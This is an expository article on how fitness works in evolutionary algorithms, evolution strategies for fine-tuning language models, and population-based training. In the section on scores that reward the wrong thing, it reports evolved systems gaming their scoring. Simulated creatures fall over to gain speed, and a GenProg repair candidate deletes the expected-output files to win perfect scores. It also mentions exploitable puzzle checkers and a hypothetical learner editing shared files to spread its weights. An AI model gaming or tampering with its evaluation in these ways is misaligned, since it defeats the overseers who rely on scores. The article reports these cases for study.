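# Designer-Specified and Endogenous Fitness in Evolutionary AI Methods

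## What fitness means in nature and in an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that improves a population of candidates by repeatedly copying some of them and changing the copies a little. The candidates may be strings of bits, neural networks, robot controllers or other programs. Engineers use these algorithms to find designs they cannot write by hand. Biologists use them to run long evolutionary experiments, which are practically impossible with living things that breed more slowly than bacteria. Researchers in the neighbouring field of artificial life build simulated worlds in which digital organisms reproduce, often with no engineering goal. All of these systems copy individuals with variation, but they differ in why some individuals leave more copies than others. Researchers call this fitness, a word with two meanings.

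In biology, the fitness of a type of rabbit is the number of offspring that a member of the type can expect to leave, and biologists measure it by counting offspring. In an evolutionary algorithm, the programmer writes a fitness function, a rule that gives every candidate a score, and the program copies candidates according to their scores. Mattiussi and Floreano (2003), in *Viability Evolution*, describe this as a reversal of the chain of causation, in which fitness is assigned first and determines reproductive success instead of being measured from it.

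The reversal does not change the arithmetic of selection. If type A leaves twice as many offspring as type B, A spreads at the same speed whether predators or a line of code caused the difference. Mattiussi and Floreano instead ask whether a programmer can directly assign what in nature results from many interacting causes, and still get the adaptive and creative power of natural evolution. They compare the programmer to a breeder, who can rank the animals first and then let only the best reproduce. Nobody can do this for a wild population, because so many circumstances affect survival and mating that examining the animals' bodies or genomes will not reveal which of them will leave the most young. Wild animals can be ranked only afterwards, by counting their offspring.

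A breeder also has to know what to rank by, which can be difficult. Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, describe how Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried in 1996 to evolve schooling in simulated fish. They failed, and concluded that finding a formula to measure schooling can be at least as hard as designing a good controller for the fish by hand.

### From scores to offspring

Lichocki, Keller and Floreano (2012) point out in *Differences in the Concept of Fitness Between Artificial Evolution and Natural Selection* that the double meaning of "fitness" can mislead biologists who use evolutionary algorithms. If a genome encodes the controller of a robot in a labyrinth, its "fitness" in the algorithm might be the time the robot needs to find the exit. A selection rule then has to convert that time into a number of offspring, and several such rules are in common use.

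The simplest rule is proportionate selection, in which the chance that candidate *i* is the parent of any given newcomer is its score divided by the sum of all the scores, *f*ᵢ / Σ*f*ⱼ. Under truncation, only a top fraction of the population may reproduce. Under tournament selection, the program draws a few candidates at random, copies the best of them, and repeats until the next generation is full. The following example applies all three rules to the same four candidates, with four places in the next generation.

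| Candidate | Score | Expected offspring, proportionate | Expected offspring, top half with equal chances | Expected offspring, tournaments of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.75 |
| B | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |

Offspring numbers keep the ratios of the scores only in the proportionate column. Biologists care only about those ratios, since doubling everyone's fitness doesn't change selection. Lichocki and colleagues therefore conclude that a score is fitness in the biologist's sense only under proportionate selection.

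Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, had individuals play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a cooperator gives up an amount *C* so that its partner gains a larger amount *B*. With probability *r*, the relatedness, an individual met its own type; otherwise it met a random member of the population. The payoffs were the scores. Their formal analysis shows that under proportionate selection, cooperators can invade a population of defectors when *r* exceeds *C*/*B*. If the program instead picks parents in proportion to their rank, the threshold is one half, however large *B* is. If it keeps the top fifth and gives them equal chances, cooperators can invade when *r* is above 0.2, and defectors can invade a population of cooperators when *r* is below 0.8. Between those values the two types coexist, each doing better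 when it is rare. Biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness, meaning reproductive success that changes with how common each type is. The game and the payoffs were the same under all three selection rules, so a programmer shapes fitness both by writing the score and by choosing the rule. According to Lichocki and colleagues, researchers rarely justify their choice of rule.

Even when each individual is scored independently, its reproductive success depends on the scores of the others. If a mutation raised A's score in the table from 4 to 14, B's expected number of offspring under proportionate selection would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, although B would perform its task as well as before. A's descendants would fill most of the four places.

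Competition among candidates does not by itself mean that an evolutionary algorithm has natural selection in it. A and B compete only for places that the program assigns, using a score and a rule that the programmer chose beforehand. Neither can take a place, defend one or copy itself. Candidates compete for limited places in any population of fixed size, but this competition does not shift control of reproduction from the designer to the candidates.

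### Breeding meets the conditions for evolution

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known summary of what natural selection requires. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population evolves while all three hold, even without competition.

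Lewontin points out that the inheritance may be genetic or cultural, and that the difference in reproduction may have any cause. Resources need not be scarce. For example, two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under natural selection if one divides faster.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that fitness need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height is heritable, then average height changes even if height makes no difference to reproductive success in the next generation. He also observes that the standard summaries do not distinguish natural from artificial selection. He does not consider this a fault, because he thinks the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. Many cases that everyone calls natural also depend on preference and choice, as when a peahen chooses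 a mate.

A dairy herd meets Lewontin's conditions, and so does a genetic algorithm, the classic kind of evolutionary algorithm, in which the candidates are strings. The strings differ, high scorers leave more copies, and the copies resemble the originals. The conditions are a good test of whether a population will evolve, but they can't be used to find out who controls its evolution, because they were deliberately stated without reference to causes.

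Godfrey-Smith points out that counting offspring can also miss differences in fitness when individuals reproduce at different speeds. Suppose that every individual splits into two, but type A does so every day and type B every second day. Each individual leaves two offspring, so the count shows no difference in fitness. Yet A multiplies by 2 each day and B only by √2, about 1.41, so A takes over. Counting offspring works when generations are synchronized, as they are in many evolutionary algorithms, where the program replaces the whole population at once. In a digital ecology, individuals reproduce at their own pace, so the rate of increase matters, and a type that reproduces quickly can outcompete one that leaves more offspring per individual.

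### Selection from outside and from inside

In 1989, the physicist Norman Packard distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic adaptation in a passage that Channon and Damper quote. In extrinsic adaptation, "a specified fitness function" governs evolution. Intrinsic adaptation happens "automatically" through the dynamics of many interacting parts that are themselves evolving. Channon and Damper call the two artificial and natural selection. They can also be named for the source of reproductive success. Designer-specified fitness comes from a score that the experimenter chose, while endogenous fitness comes from what individuals do to survive and reproduce in a shared world.

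Human involvement in an experiment does not determine whether fitness is designer-specified or endogenous. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed RNA molecules with a copying enzyme and the building blocks of RNA. Ordinary RNA and a mutant both doubled every minute in this mixture. When it also contained a chemical that slows copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant, which was resistant, every 2.0. At those rates, and with ample ingredients, equal starting numbers would become more than a thousand mutants for each ordinary molecule in forty minutes. The experimenters strongly influenced what evolved by choosing the chemical, but they did not score or rank the molecules. The mutant had an advantage because it was copied faster.

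"Inside" and "outside" can also apply to one part of a system and not to another. The artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor makes this precise. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, names three processes that any evolutionary system must carry out in some form, which in simplified notation are these:

- Generation, *p* = *M*(*g*, *c*ₐ, *c*ᵦ). A genome *g* gives rise to a body and behaviour *p*, in physical surroundings *c*ₐ and among other organisms *c*ᵦ.
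- Evaluation, (*l*, *s*, *m*) = *E*(*p*, *c*ₐ, *c*ᵦ). The behaviour, in those surroundings, leads to a lifetime *l*, a schedule of reproduction *s* and a set of mates *m*.
- Reproduction with variation, *g*′ = *R*(*p*, *m*). The individual and its mates, if it has any, yield a new genome *g*′.

Unlike Lewontin's list, this one combines variation and heredity and includes the step from genome to behaviour. Other organisms may be the largest influence on fitness in a forest, but they have no effect on the evaluation in an algorithm that tests each candidate alone against a fixed task.

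Each process can be extrinsic, meaning that the programmer adds a special-purpose mechanism for it, or intrinsic, meaning that the system's own components carry it out. Taylor judged in 2018 that some or most of the three processes were extrinsic in every existing artificial system. He prefers intrinsic processes mainly because they can evolve. If organisms do their own copying, mutations can alter how they copy, how well they correct errors and how they recombine. A programmer could add code that modifies an extrinsic copying routine during the run, but the routine would change only in the ways that code allows.

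Taylor's framework also implies that whether selection counts as extrinsic depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Among the ways evolution can change its own evaluation from within, he lists the appearance of an intelligent species that farms. A farmer who selects wheat according to a fixed idea of a good ear is outside the system if it contains only the wheat, but inside it if it contains the whole biosphere. Calling a process artificial or natural therefore assumes a choice of boundary.

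### Three questions to ask of any system

Packard's contrast combines three properties that can vary independently: whether an individual's score depends on the other individuals, what turns success into copies, and whether evolved traits can change either the scoring or the copying.

Lewontin's bacteria show that whether an organism's success depends on others is independent of whether it copies itself. In unlimited broth, a cell's rate of division does not depend on its neighbours, but the cells do all the copying themselves. Karl Sims's work has the opposite combination. He evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, and Ray (1996), in *Karl Sims*, describes some of them competing in pairs for possession of a block. Each creature had to adapt to its opponent's body and tactics, so its success depended heavily on other creatures, but the software did all the copying.

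In Sims's contest, a new way of grabbing the block changes how hard it is for every other creature to win, but no creature can evolve a way to leave the contest or to be scored on anything except the block. Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* makes the same criticism of most work of this kind, in which populations drive each other's evolution within a game the designer specified but cannot invent new games. It contrasts this work with systems where individuals need a limited resource, such as computer memory, to survive and reproduce. In those systems, scarcity does produce natural selection, because obtaining the resource is part of how an individual reproduces.

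Thomas Ray, the biologist who built Tierra, a world of self-replicating programs, sorted the systems of his day along similar lines. He saw the field's history as one of experimenters gradually giving up control. Ray (1996) put the genetic algorithm at one end, where the software dictates the form of the solution, the fitness function, the genetic operators and the method of replication. He called this "total control". His comparison table has a column for interaction, which records whether fitness depends partly on other members of the population (Ray, 1996, *Interaction*). Another column grades natural selection: blank for a fixed external fitness function, A where a user selects by taste, P where natural selection is partial, and X where success depends only on the ability to survive and reproduce (Ray, 1996, *Natural Selection*). The grades compare with the three questions as follows.

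| Kind of system | Ray's mark | Does the score depend on the others? | Who turns success into copies? | Can evolved traits change either? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed external score, such as swimming speed | Blank | No | The software | No |
| Pictures that a viewer breeds by taste | A | Through the viewer's comparisons | The viewer picks parents, the software copies | Only by swaying the viewer |
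| Sims's contest for a block | P | Yes | The software | They change how hard it is to win, but not the prize or the copying |
| Self-replicating programs | X | Yes | The programs | Yes, both |

Sims also evolved pictures, which are harder to classify. The user looked over an array of twenty abstract images and chose one or two as parents of the next array. Ray (1996), in *Aesthetic Selection*, treats this as a loosening of the fitness function, since the user's criteria are whimsical and shift with every new set of choices. That description is fair, because no rule exists in advance and the images that evolve can influence what the user comes to like. But the user is still a breeder, since an image that nobody picks leaves no descendants.

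An X grades only selection, so the designer may still have specified other parts of the system. In an overview of natural selection in digital media, Ray (1996) writes that PolyWorld, Larry Yaeger's simulated world of creatures with neural networks, "evolved freely by natural selection", but the same passage lists seven behaviours that Yaeger had specified in advance, including mating and fighting. The top grade is open to dispute even for selection. Channon and Damper find a degree of artificial selection even in Tierra, because the system deletes the oldest programs to free memory and removes those that cause errors sooner.

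## Selection by a fixed score: genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and population-based training

Genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and population-based training are all at the end of Ray's scale where a score written by the designer governs reproduction, but they use the score differently. In a genetic algorithm, it determines how many offspring each individual has. In an evolution strategy, it determines the direction in which a single set of parameters moves. In population-based training, it determines which of several learners are overwritten with copies of better ones.

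### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The designer of a genetic algorithm first decides what the strings stand for. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* (Toffoli, 2000) gives the examples of an ordered list of cities on a salesman's route and a list of an aeroplane's design parameters. The same code can copy and vary both kinds of string without any information about what they mean, because only the fitness function connects a string to the problem.

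Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, mention a test problem called Counting Ones, in which a string of zeros and ones scores a point for each one it contains. Suppose the designer sets the population size at four and chooses proportionate selection, so that each draw picks string *i* with probability *p*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ / Σ*f*ⱼ, its share of the total score. Over *N* draws, string *i* is picked as a parent an average of *Np*ᵢ times. The scores below add up to 16 and string A scores 6, so each draw picks A with probability 6/16.

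| String | Bits | Score | Chance per draw | Expected places in four draws | Places in this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11101101 | 6 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | 00101111 | 5 | 0.3125 | 1.25 | 1 |
| C | 10010010 | 3 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 1 |
| D | 00001001 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column shows one possible result of the four draws. A string stays in the pool after it is drawn, which is how A was drawn twice. D was not drawn, which happens in about 59% of such generations.

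The program now recombines the parents, pairing A with B and C with A. It cuts both strings in a pair at the same random point and swaps the ends. For A and B, a cut after the sixth bit turns 111011|01 and 100100|10 into 11101110, which scores 6, and 10010001, which scores 3. For C and A, a cut after the third bit turns 001|01111 and 111|01101 into 00101101, which scores 4, and 11101111, which scores 7. Selection had already raised the average score from 4 to 5, and recombination leaves it there because the four children have 20 ones between them, as the four parents did. But recombination has produced a string that scores higher than any in the first generation.

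The program then mutates the children. If the designer sets the chance of a flip at 1 in 32 per bit, the program flips, on average, one of the 32 bits each generation. Suppose it flips the fourth bit of 10010001, which lowers that string's score to 2. The children then replace the parents, and the new population scores 7, 4, 2 and 6. All four strings carry bits from A, and none descends from D.

Many designers save the best string unchanged, a practice called elitism. Designers also choose how often to recombine pairs of strings. At a rate of 0.9, a tenth of the pairs pass on exact copies. They can replace random mutation with a language model that rewrites a program. They also decide when to stop, usually after a set number of generations.

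This procedure works well when the score can rank imperfect solutions. Vié and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Deaven and Ho, who used a genetic algorithm to find the lowest-energy arrangement of a group of atoms. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of atoms, yet the algorithm quickly found the best one and outperformed simulated annealing, a standard random search method. The score in this case was energy, which comes from physics and applies to every arrangement, good or bad.

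Toffoli asks the reader to imagine evolving a camera. A score based only on whether the device takes pictures gives no guidance until a working camera appears. To keep selection going, the designer has to reward intermediate steps in the right order, which requires knowing what a camera looks like and how to build one, so the designer ends up doing much of the work that the algorithm was meant to save.

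Toffoli thinks natural evolution avoids this difficulty because nothing specifies its product in advance. Selection required only that the cheetah have some advantage over other animals. It looks designed for speed, but stealth or a different metabolism might have served instead. A breeder who insists on speed rules out those alternatives. This is why evolution in the wild can surprise us, but it is no reason for an engineer who needs a particular product, such as a camera, to give up the score.

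### Evolution strategies keep one parent and discard the copies

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1970s or earlier, usually work on lists of numbers instead of strings of symbols. Older versions keep a population. In the (μ+λ) scheme, μ parents produce λ mutated offspring, and the program keeps the best μ of the parents and offspring combined. A good parent can survive for many generations while its descendants compete with those of other parents.

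The version now common in machine learning keeps only one list of numbers, the parameter vector θ. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cycle with these steps:

1. The program draws *n* lists of random noise, ε₁ to εₙ, each as long as θ.
2. It makes *n* copies of the model and adds noise to each, giving θ + σεᵢ. The designer sets σ, the size of the noise.
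3. It tests every copy and records its score *F*ᵢ, using a task and a measure that the designer chose.
4. It moves θ along the score-weighted average of the noise:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · (1/*n*σ) · Σ*F*ᵢεᵢ

The designer also sets α, the size of the step. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, currently 1, and its score is −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. With σ = 0.1 and noise of +1 and −1, the program tests the values 1.1 and 0.9, which score −3.61 and −4.41. The weighted sum is −3.61 + 4.41 = 0.80, and dividing by *n*σ = 0.2 gives 4, the slope of the score at θ = 1. If α is 0.1, the parameter moves to 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4.

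Neither copy had the value 1.4, and neither survives. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the program adds noise to the model, tests it, and then subtracts the same noise to get the original back. It keeps only each copy's score and the random seed from which it can regenerate the noise. The new θ is the parent of every copy in the next round.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection require some types to leave more descendants than others, but here no copy leaves any. A mutation that made a copy better at surviving or spreading would have no later generation in which to use that advantage, and it could influence θ only through the score.

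In this version, the copies have one joint offspring, the next θ, so they differ in how much they influence it and not in number of descendants. They can all be regarded as its parents, since each contributes in proportion to its score, and Salimans and colleagues describe evolution strategies in general as recombining the best individuals. But a copy's influence can be negative, unlike an organism's number of offspring. Qiu and colleagues rescale the scores so that their average is zero, and a copy that does worse than average then pushes θ away from its own noise.

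The method is closer to gradient ascent, which follows the slope of a function uphill. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove under mild assumptions that the update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters *d* grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. With larger noise, the update approximates that gradient less closely, because the method improves the average score of models sampled around θ instead of the score of θ itself.

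### From walking robots to language models

The method is attractive in practice because the copies can run on separate machines. If every machine has the others' random seeds, they need to exchange only scores. With 1,440 parallel workers, Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. On Atari games, an hour of training used about as much computation as a published one-day run of A3C, a reinforcement-learning method. The results were better than A3C's on 23 games and worse on 28.

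Those networks were small, but Qiu and colleagues showed that evolution strategies can also fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, where many researchers had assumed random noise would be hopeless. They fine-tuned every parameter of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies per round. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The comparison methods included GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. The evolution strategy raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best GRPO setup. It raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best GRPO setup. The researchers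 used the same evolution strategy settings for every model but tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each.

Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. Ordinary noise for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL produces the noise by multiplying two thin matrices, which in the simplest case takes only 8,192 random numbers. Each copy's noise is very restricted, but the sum over many copies isn't. For billion-parameter models with large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster.

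Their largest population had 1,048,576 copies, all from a single lineage. They used it to train a small language model from scratch in 8-bit integer arithmetic, a format in which backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, needs special care. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a conventionally trained Transformer of the same depth and width. This modest gain took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and they present the method as an option for when data are scarce but computing power is plentiful.

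A 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown, against 23% with GRPO on the same hardware and in the same time. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. Both models were RWKV models, whose low memory use suits large populations. On Qwen Transformers, a more common design, EGGROLL only roughly matched GRPO. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) improved the method by testing each direction of noise once instead of twice. They compared the two versions in fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and equal training time. The new version did better in eleven settings and was not significantly worse in any.

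Because the method needs only one number per copy, the score can depend on several outputs at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses this to train metacognition, which requires a score that compares a model's answer with its separate answer about what it knows. Gradient training on individual examples is poorly suited to such a comparison.

Researchers disagree about what happens to abilities that the score doesn't measure. If the score measures only arithmetic, for example, an update can damage a model's French without lowering the score. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) extended the work of Qiu and colleagues to more datasets and longer training, and concluded that evolution strategies cause models to lose existing abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes such losses to overfitting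 on the training set, and reports that untrained abilities largely survive under suitable settings. It also found that models trained with evolution strategies solved a wider range of problems than GRPO-trained models when allowed several attempts. The later result suggests that forgetting is avoidable if the designer chooses suitable settings.

### Population-based training copies what a learner has learned

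Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method that combines selection with ordinary learning. It trains several neural networks, called workers, in parallel. Each has weights θ, which gradient descent adjusts, and hyperparameters *h*, settings such as the learning rate that gradient descent leaves alone. In one common version, the cycle goes as follows:

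1. Each worker trains for a while by gradient descent with its own settings.
2. The program evaluates the worker on a metric that the designer chose.
3. If the worker ranks in the bottom 20%, the program picks another at random from the top 20% and copies both its weights and its settings over those of the weak worker.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

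A worker that inherits a learning rate of 0.0010 therefore continues at 0.0008 or 0.0012. The designer decides how long to train between comparisons, which settings may change, how many workers to replace and what to measure. This measure can differ from the one that gradient descent optimizes. In an English-to-German translation experiment, workers learned by gradient descent, but the program selected them by BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations. This produced a BLEU score of 22.65 on the test set, compared with 22.30 for a baseline that experts had tuned heavily. On a set of navigation and memory games, a population of 40 reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 workers that trained separately with random settings.

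Inheritance in this method is Lamarckian, meaning that offspring receive what their parents learned during life. In Taylor's notation, *g*′ would include everything the parent had learned from experience. Mutation usually changes only the settings, as *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) makes explicit in a formal account of the method, while the weights change through learning.

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments and found that all the final workers descended from a single initial one, although other branches had survived for a long time. They attribute this partly to the method's greediness. But common ancestry alone is weak evidence that the founder was the best. No new founders enter the population, so the number of founding lines can only fall, and it would eventually reach one even if the program copied workers at random.

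Greedy selection has a clearer effect on the settings. The designer wants a good final network, but the method copies the workers that are ahead at each comparison. Lowering the learning rate often brings a quick gain, so workers with a low rate tend to be copied, even where a high rate would have given a better final network. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the rate high for much of the training, and that the method can therefore perform worse than they do.

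DeepMind later trained game-playing agents this way, including Capture the Flag agents whose scores depended on their opponents. More recently, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained populations of eight language models, each by reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers. Because scores on small validation sets are noisy, the program changes a learner's settings only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best learner by more than a small margin. Only if it trails by a larger margin does the program also replace its weights with those of a stronger learner. Those weights may come from a checkpoint saved earlier in the run, so a model can become a parent after its own learner has changed.

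On logic puzzles, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared this with eight independent learners that had the same computing budget.

| Average test accuracy | Well-tuned starting settings | Poor starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying with mutation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

With good settings, the population's best learner scored 78.1%, barely above the best independent learner's 78.0%. The population helped mostly by rescuing learners that would otherwise have failed. Poor settings lowered the independent learners' scores by about 35 points, and copying weights alone recovered 29 of those points. In another experiment, on a mix of tasks including mathematics and programming, new independent learners were given the settings that a population had arrived at. They beat the original independent learners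 but not the population.

Xu and colleagues had to correct errors in the scoring. Before training, they found that about half the boards in one sliding puzzle were unsolvable, so a model could earn about half the points for that puzzle by always answering "no solution". They replaced the boards and repaired the automatic checkers for 13 of the puzzle families. Without these fixes, the population would have spread the weights of whichever learner gained most from the errors, because the copying rule uses only the score.

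### Who controls the copying

Xu and colleagues call their system decentralized. Each learner's program reads the others' results from shared files and determines whether to copy, with no central coordinator. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) instead used a central controller to train WaveNet, a model that generates speech. The difference matters to engineers, but neither design gives the neural networks control of reproduction. In both systems, code outside the networks copies a strong learner's weights over a weak one's, and a network affects this process only through its score.

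One inherited setting in the system of Xu and colleagues, the temperature during testing, directly affects evaluation because it controls how random a model's answers are. It can mutate separately from the temperature during training, so a lineage can improve its score without changing its weights, though only within the range that the researchers allowed.

A selection rule can be imposed from outside even when the things it copies contain their own competition. Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Many Worlds*, applied population-based training to whole simulated worlds in which small neural networks compete for territory on a grid. Within a world, a network that loses its hold on a cell dies out there without being ranked. The program also scores each world on how much its behaviour and appearance differ from those of other worlds, and replaces the lowest-scoring worlds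 with mutated copies of the highest. Winning territory inside a world therefore did not get that world copied, and a network that took over completely could even get its world replaced, since the score was meant to penalize monocultures. Some worlds developed clusters that sent out smaller clusters to colonize distant areas.

The three methods compare as follows.

| | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy with one parameter vector | Population-based training |
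|---|---|---|---|
| Lineages | Several compete over many generations | One, with no rivals | Several compete, often until one founder's line remains |
| Inheritance | Recombined and mutated strings | The shared vector absorbs a weighted sum of the noise | Learned weights, plus mutated settings |
| Effect of a high score | More offspring | More influence on the next vector | Protection from replacement, and a chance to be the donor |
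| Control of copying | Selection rule in the software | Fixed number of copies each round | Replacement rule in the software |

Unscored traits, such as a program's length or mutation rate, have time to accumulate when lineages persist, as they do in genetic algorithms and population-based training but not in evolution strategies, which discard their copies. Persistent lineages are not enough to give candidates control over reproduction. A trait must also be able to affect copying other than through the score. For example, if a learner in the system of Xu and colleagues could edit the shared files, it could spread its weights without solving any puzzles.

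## Traits that evolve although the score never mentions them

Unexpected traits can evolve under a fixed score in two ways. The score may reward something other than what the designer wanted, or a trait that the score ignores may help protect a lineage from damage during copying. Only the second involves a cause of reproductive success that the designer did not write into the score.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

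*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary experiments that went differently than planned. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve walking creatures built from blocks, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to keep going. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before he began to reward movement.

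Another account concerns GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, candidates scored higher the closer their output was to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted these files when it ran, and with the files missing, every candidate received a perfect score.

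In both experiments, the designer alone controlled selection, because the software copied whatever scored well. Sims's creatures did move fast by the measure he had chosen. The GenProg case is stranger because a candidate altered the scoring, but its peers received the same perfect score, so it gained no advantage over them. The candidate could still influence copying only through the score. In cases like these, the designer can correct the problem by rewriting the score or forbidding the behaviour.

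### Useless code that protects useful code

Genetic programming is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are computer programs, usually of variable length. In the most common version, each program is a tree of operations, and recombination replaces a random branch of one parent with a branch from another. Researchers noticed early on that the evolved programs filled up with code that did nothing, such as a double negation or a branch that runs only if 2 is less than 1. Such code doesn't affect a score that counts only correct outputs. Researchers call it "introns", after noncoding stretches of DNA, and use "bloat" to mean program growth without a matching gain in performance.

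Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, proposed that this code protects the rest of the program. Recombination that hits working code usually makes the program worse, while recombination that hits useless code does no harm. Let *f* be a program's score, *q* the chance that a copy undergoes recombination, and *d* the chance that a hit on working code does damage. If *E* is the length of the working code and *L* the total length, then *E*/*L* is the chance that recombination hits working code. Under proportionate selection, the program spreads according to its effective fitness:

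effective fitness = *f* × (1 − *q* × *d* × *E*/*L*)

Suppose that *q* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.8, and that two programs have the same score and the same amount of working code.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 10 |
| Working instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Total instructions | 25 | 100 |
| Chance that a copy is damaged | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144 |
| Effective fitness | 4.24 | 8.56 |

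If selection gives each program 100 copies, about 42 of A's and 86 of B's will still work as their parent did. Even if B's score were only 5, its effective fitness would be 4.28, and it would spread slightly faster than A. Nordin and Banzhaf point out that a program can gain a larger share of the next generation in this way despite performing worse.

Under the formula, a lineage can protect itself from damage by recombination by shortening its working code or adding useless code. Nordin and Banzhaf observed both when they evolved programs to reproduce a mathematical function. To measure the working code, they replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and checked whether the output changed. The working code shrank after the first few generations. Total length then began to grow exponentially, and damage from recombination became less common. A penalty on length removed the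 useless code, but at the strength they tried it also kept the population from reaching an optimal solution.

*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews several explanations of bloat other than protection. Useless code may spread by hitchhiking, which means that it happens to sit next to useful code. There are also many more long programs than short ones that produce any given behaviour, so a population that has stopped improving may drift towards long programs even if length brings no benefit. Or recombination may keep producing very short programs that score badly, and selection then raises the average length by removing them. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still describes protection as only "one prominent theory".

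Two experiments support the idea that extra, useless code protects a program's working code from mutation. *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) reports that extra code improved fitness when each program could mutate only once, but brought no advantage when every instruction could mutate separately. This difference fits the idea because a single mutation may land in the extra code and spare the rest, but if every instruction carries its own risk, the working code is equally exposed however much extra code surrounds it.

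Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, studied what happens after a problem has been solved. In a typical run, all 500 programs passed all 64 tests by generation 312, so the score no longer distinguished between them. Recombination still occasionally produced a child that failed a test, and 90% of these children came from a main parent that was smaller than average. Selection removed them, so smaller programs left fewer descendants and the programs kept growing over thousands of generations. With selection switched off, program size rose and fell without a consistent trend.

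Padding brings diminishing returns. In the example above, doubling B's length to 200 instructions would raise the share of undamaged copies from 85.6% to 92.8%, and doubling it again would add less than four percentage points. Langdon's longest runs, which lasted up to 100,000 generations and produced some programs with more than a hundred million nodes, suggest that bloat has a limit.

### Inherited mutation rates

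A lineage can also protect its offspring by mutating less, if the designer lets the mutation rate evolve. In self-adaptation, which Vié and colleagues list among the ways to avoid setting parameters by hand, each genome can carry its own mutation rate along with its solution. The program changes the rate slightly when it copies the genome. It does not score the rate, but a rate that tends to produce successful descendants spreads with them. Designers hope that evolution will find the best rate this way.

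Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested whether evolving mutation rates would settle at the best rate for long-term adaptation. They used Avida, a system of self-replicating programs that compete for space. They first ran populations for about 15,000 generations at each of 15 fixed mutation rates. The best results came at about 4.6 mutations per copy, in genomes of 100 instructions. Then they let organisms inherit their rates with small random changes, starting some populations at 10 mutations per copy and others at 0.001. In both cases the rates ended far below 4.6, even though the rates that started at 10 passed through the best rate on the way down.

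At the best fixed rate, a typical population ended more than 10¹⁴ times as fit as its ancestor. When the rate could evolve, a typical population ended only about 40,000 times as fit if the rate started high, and 17 times as fit if it started low.

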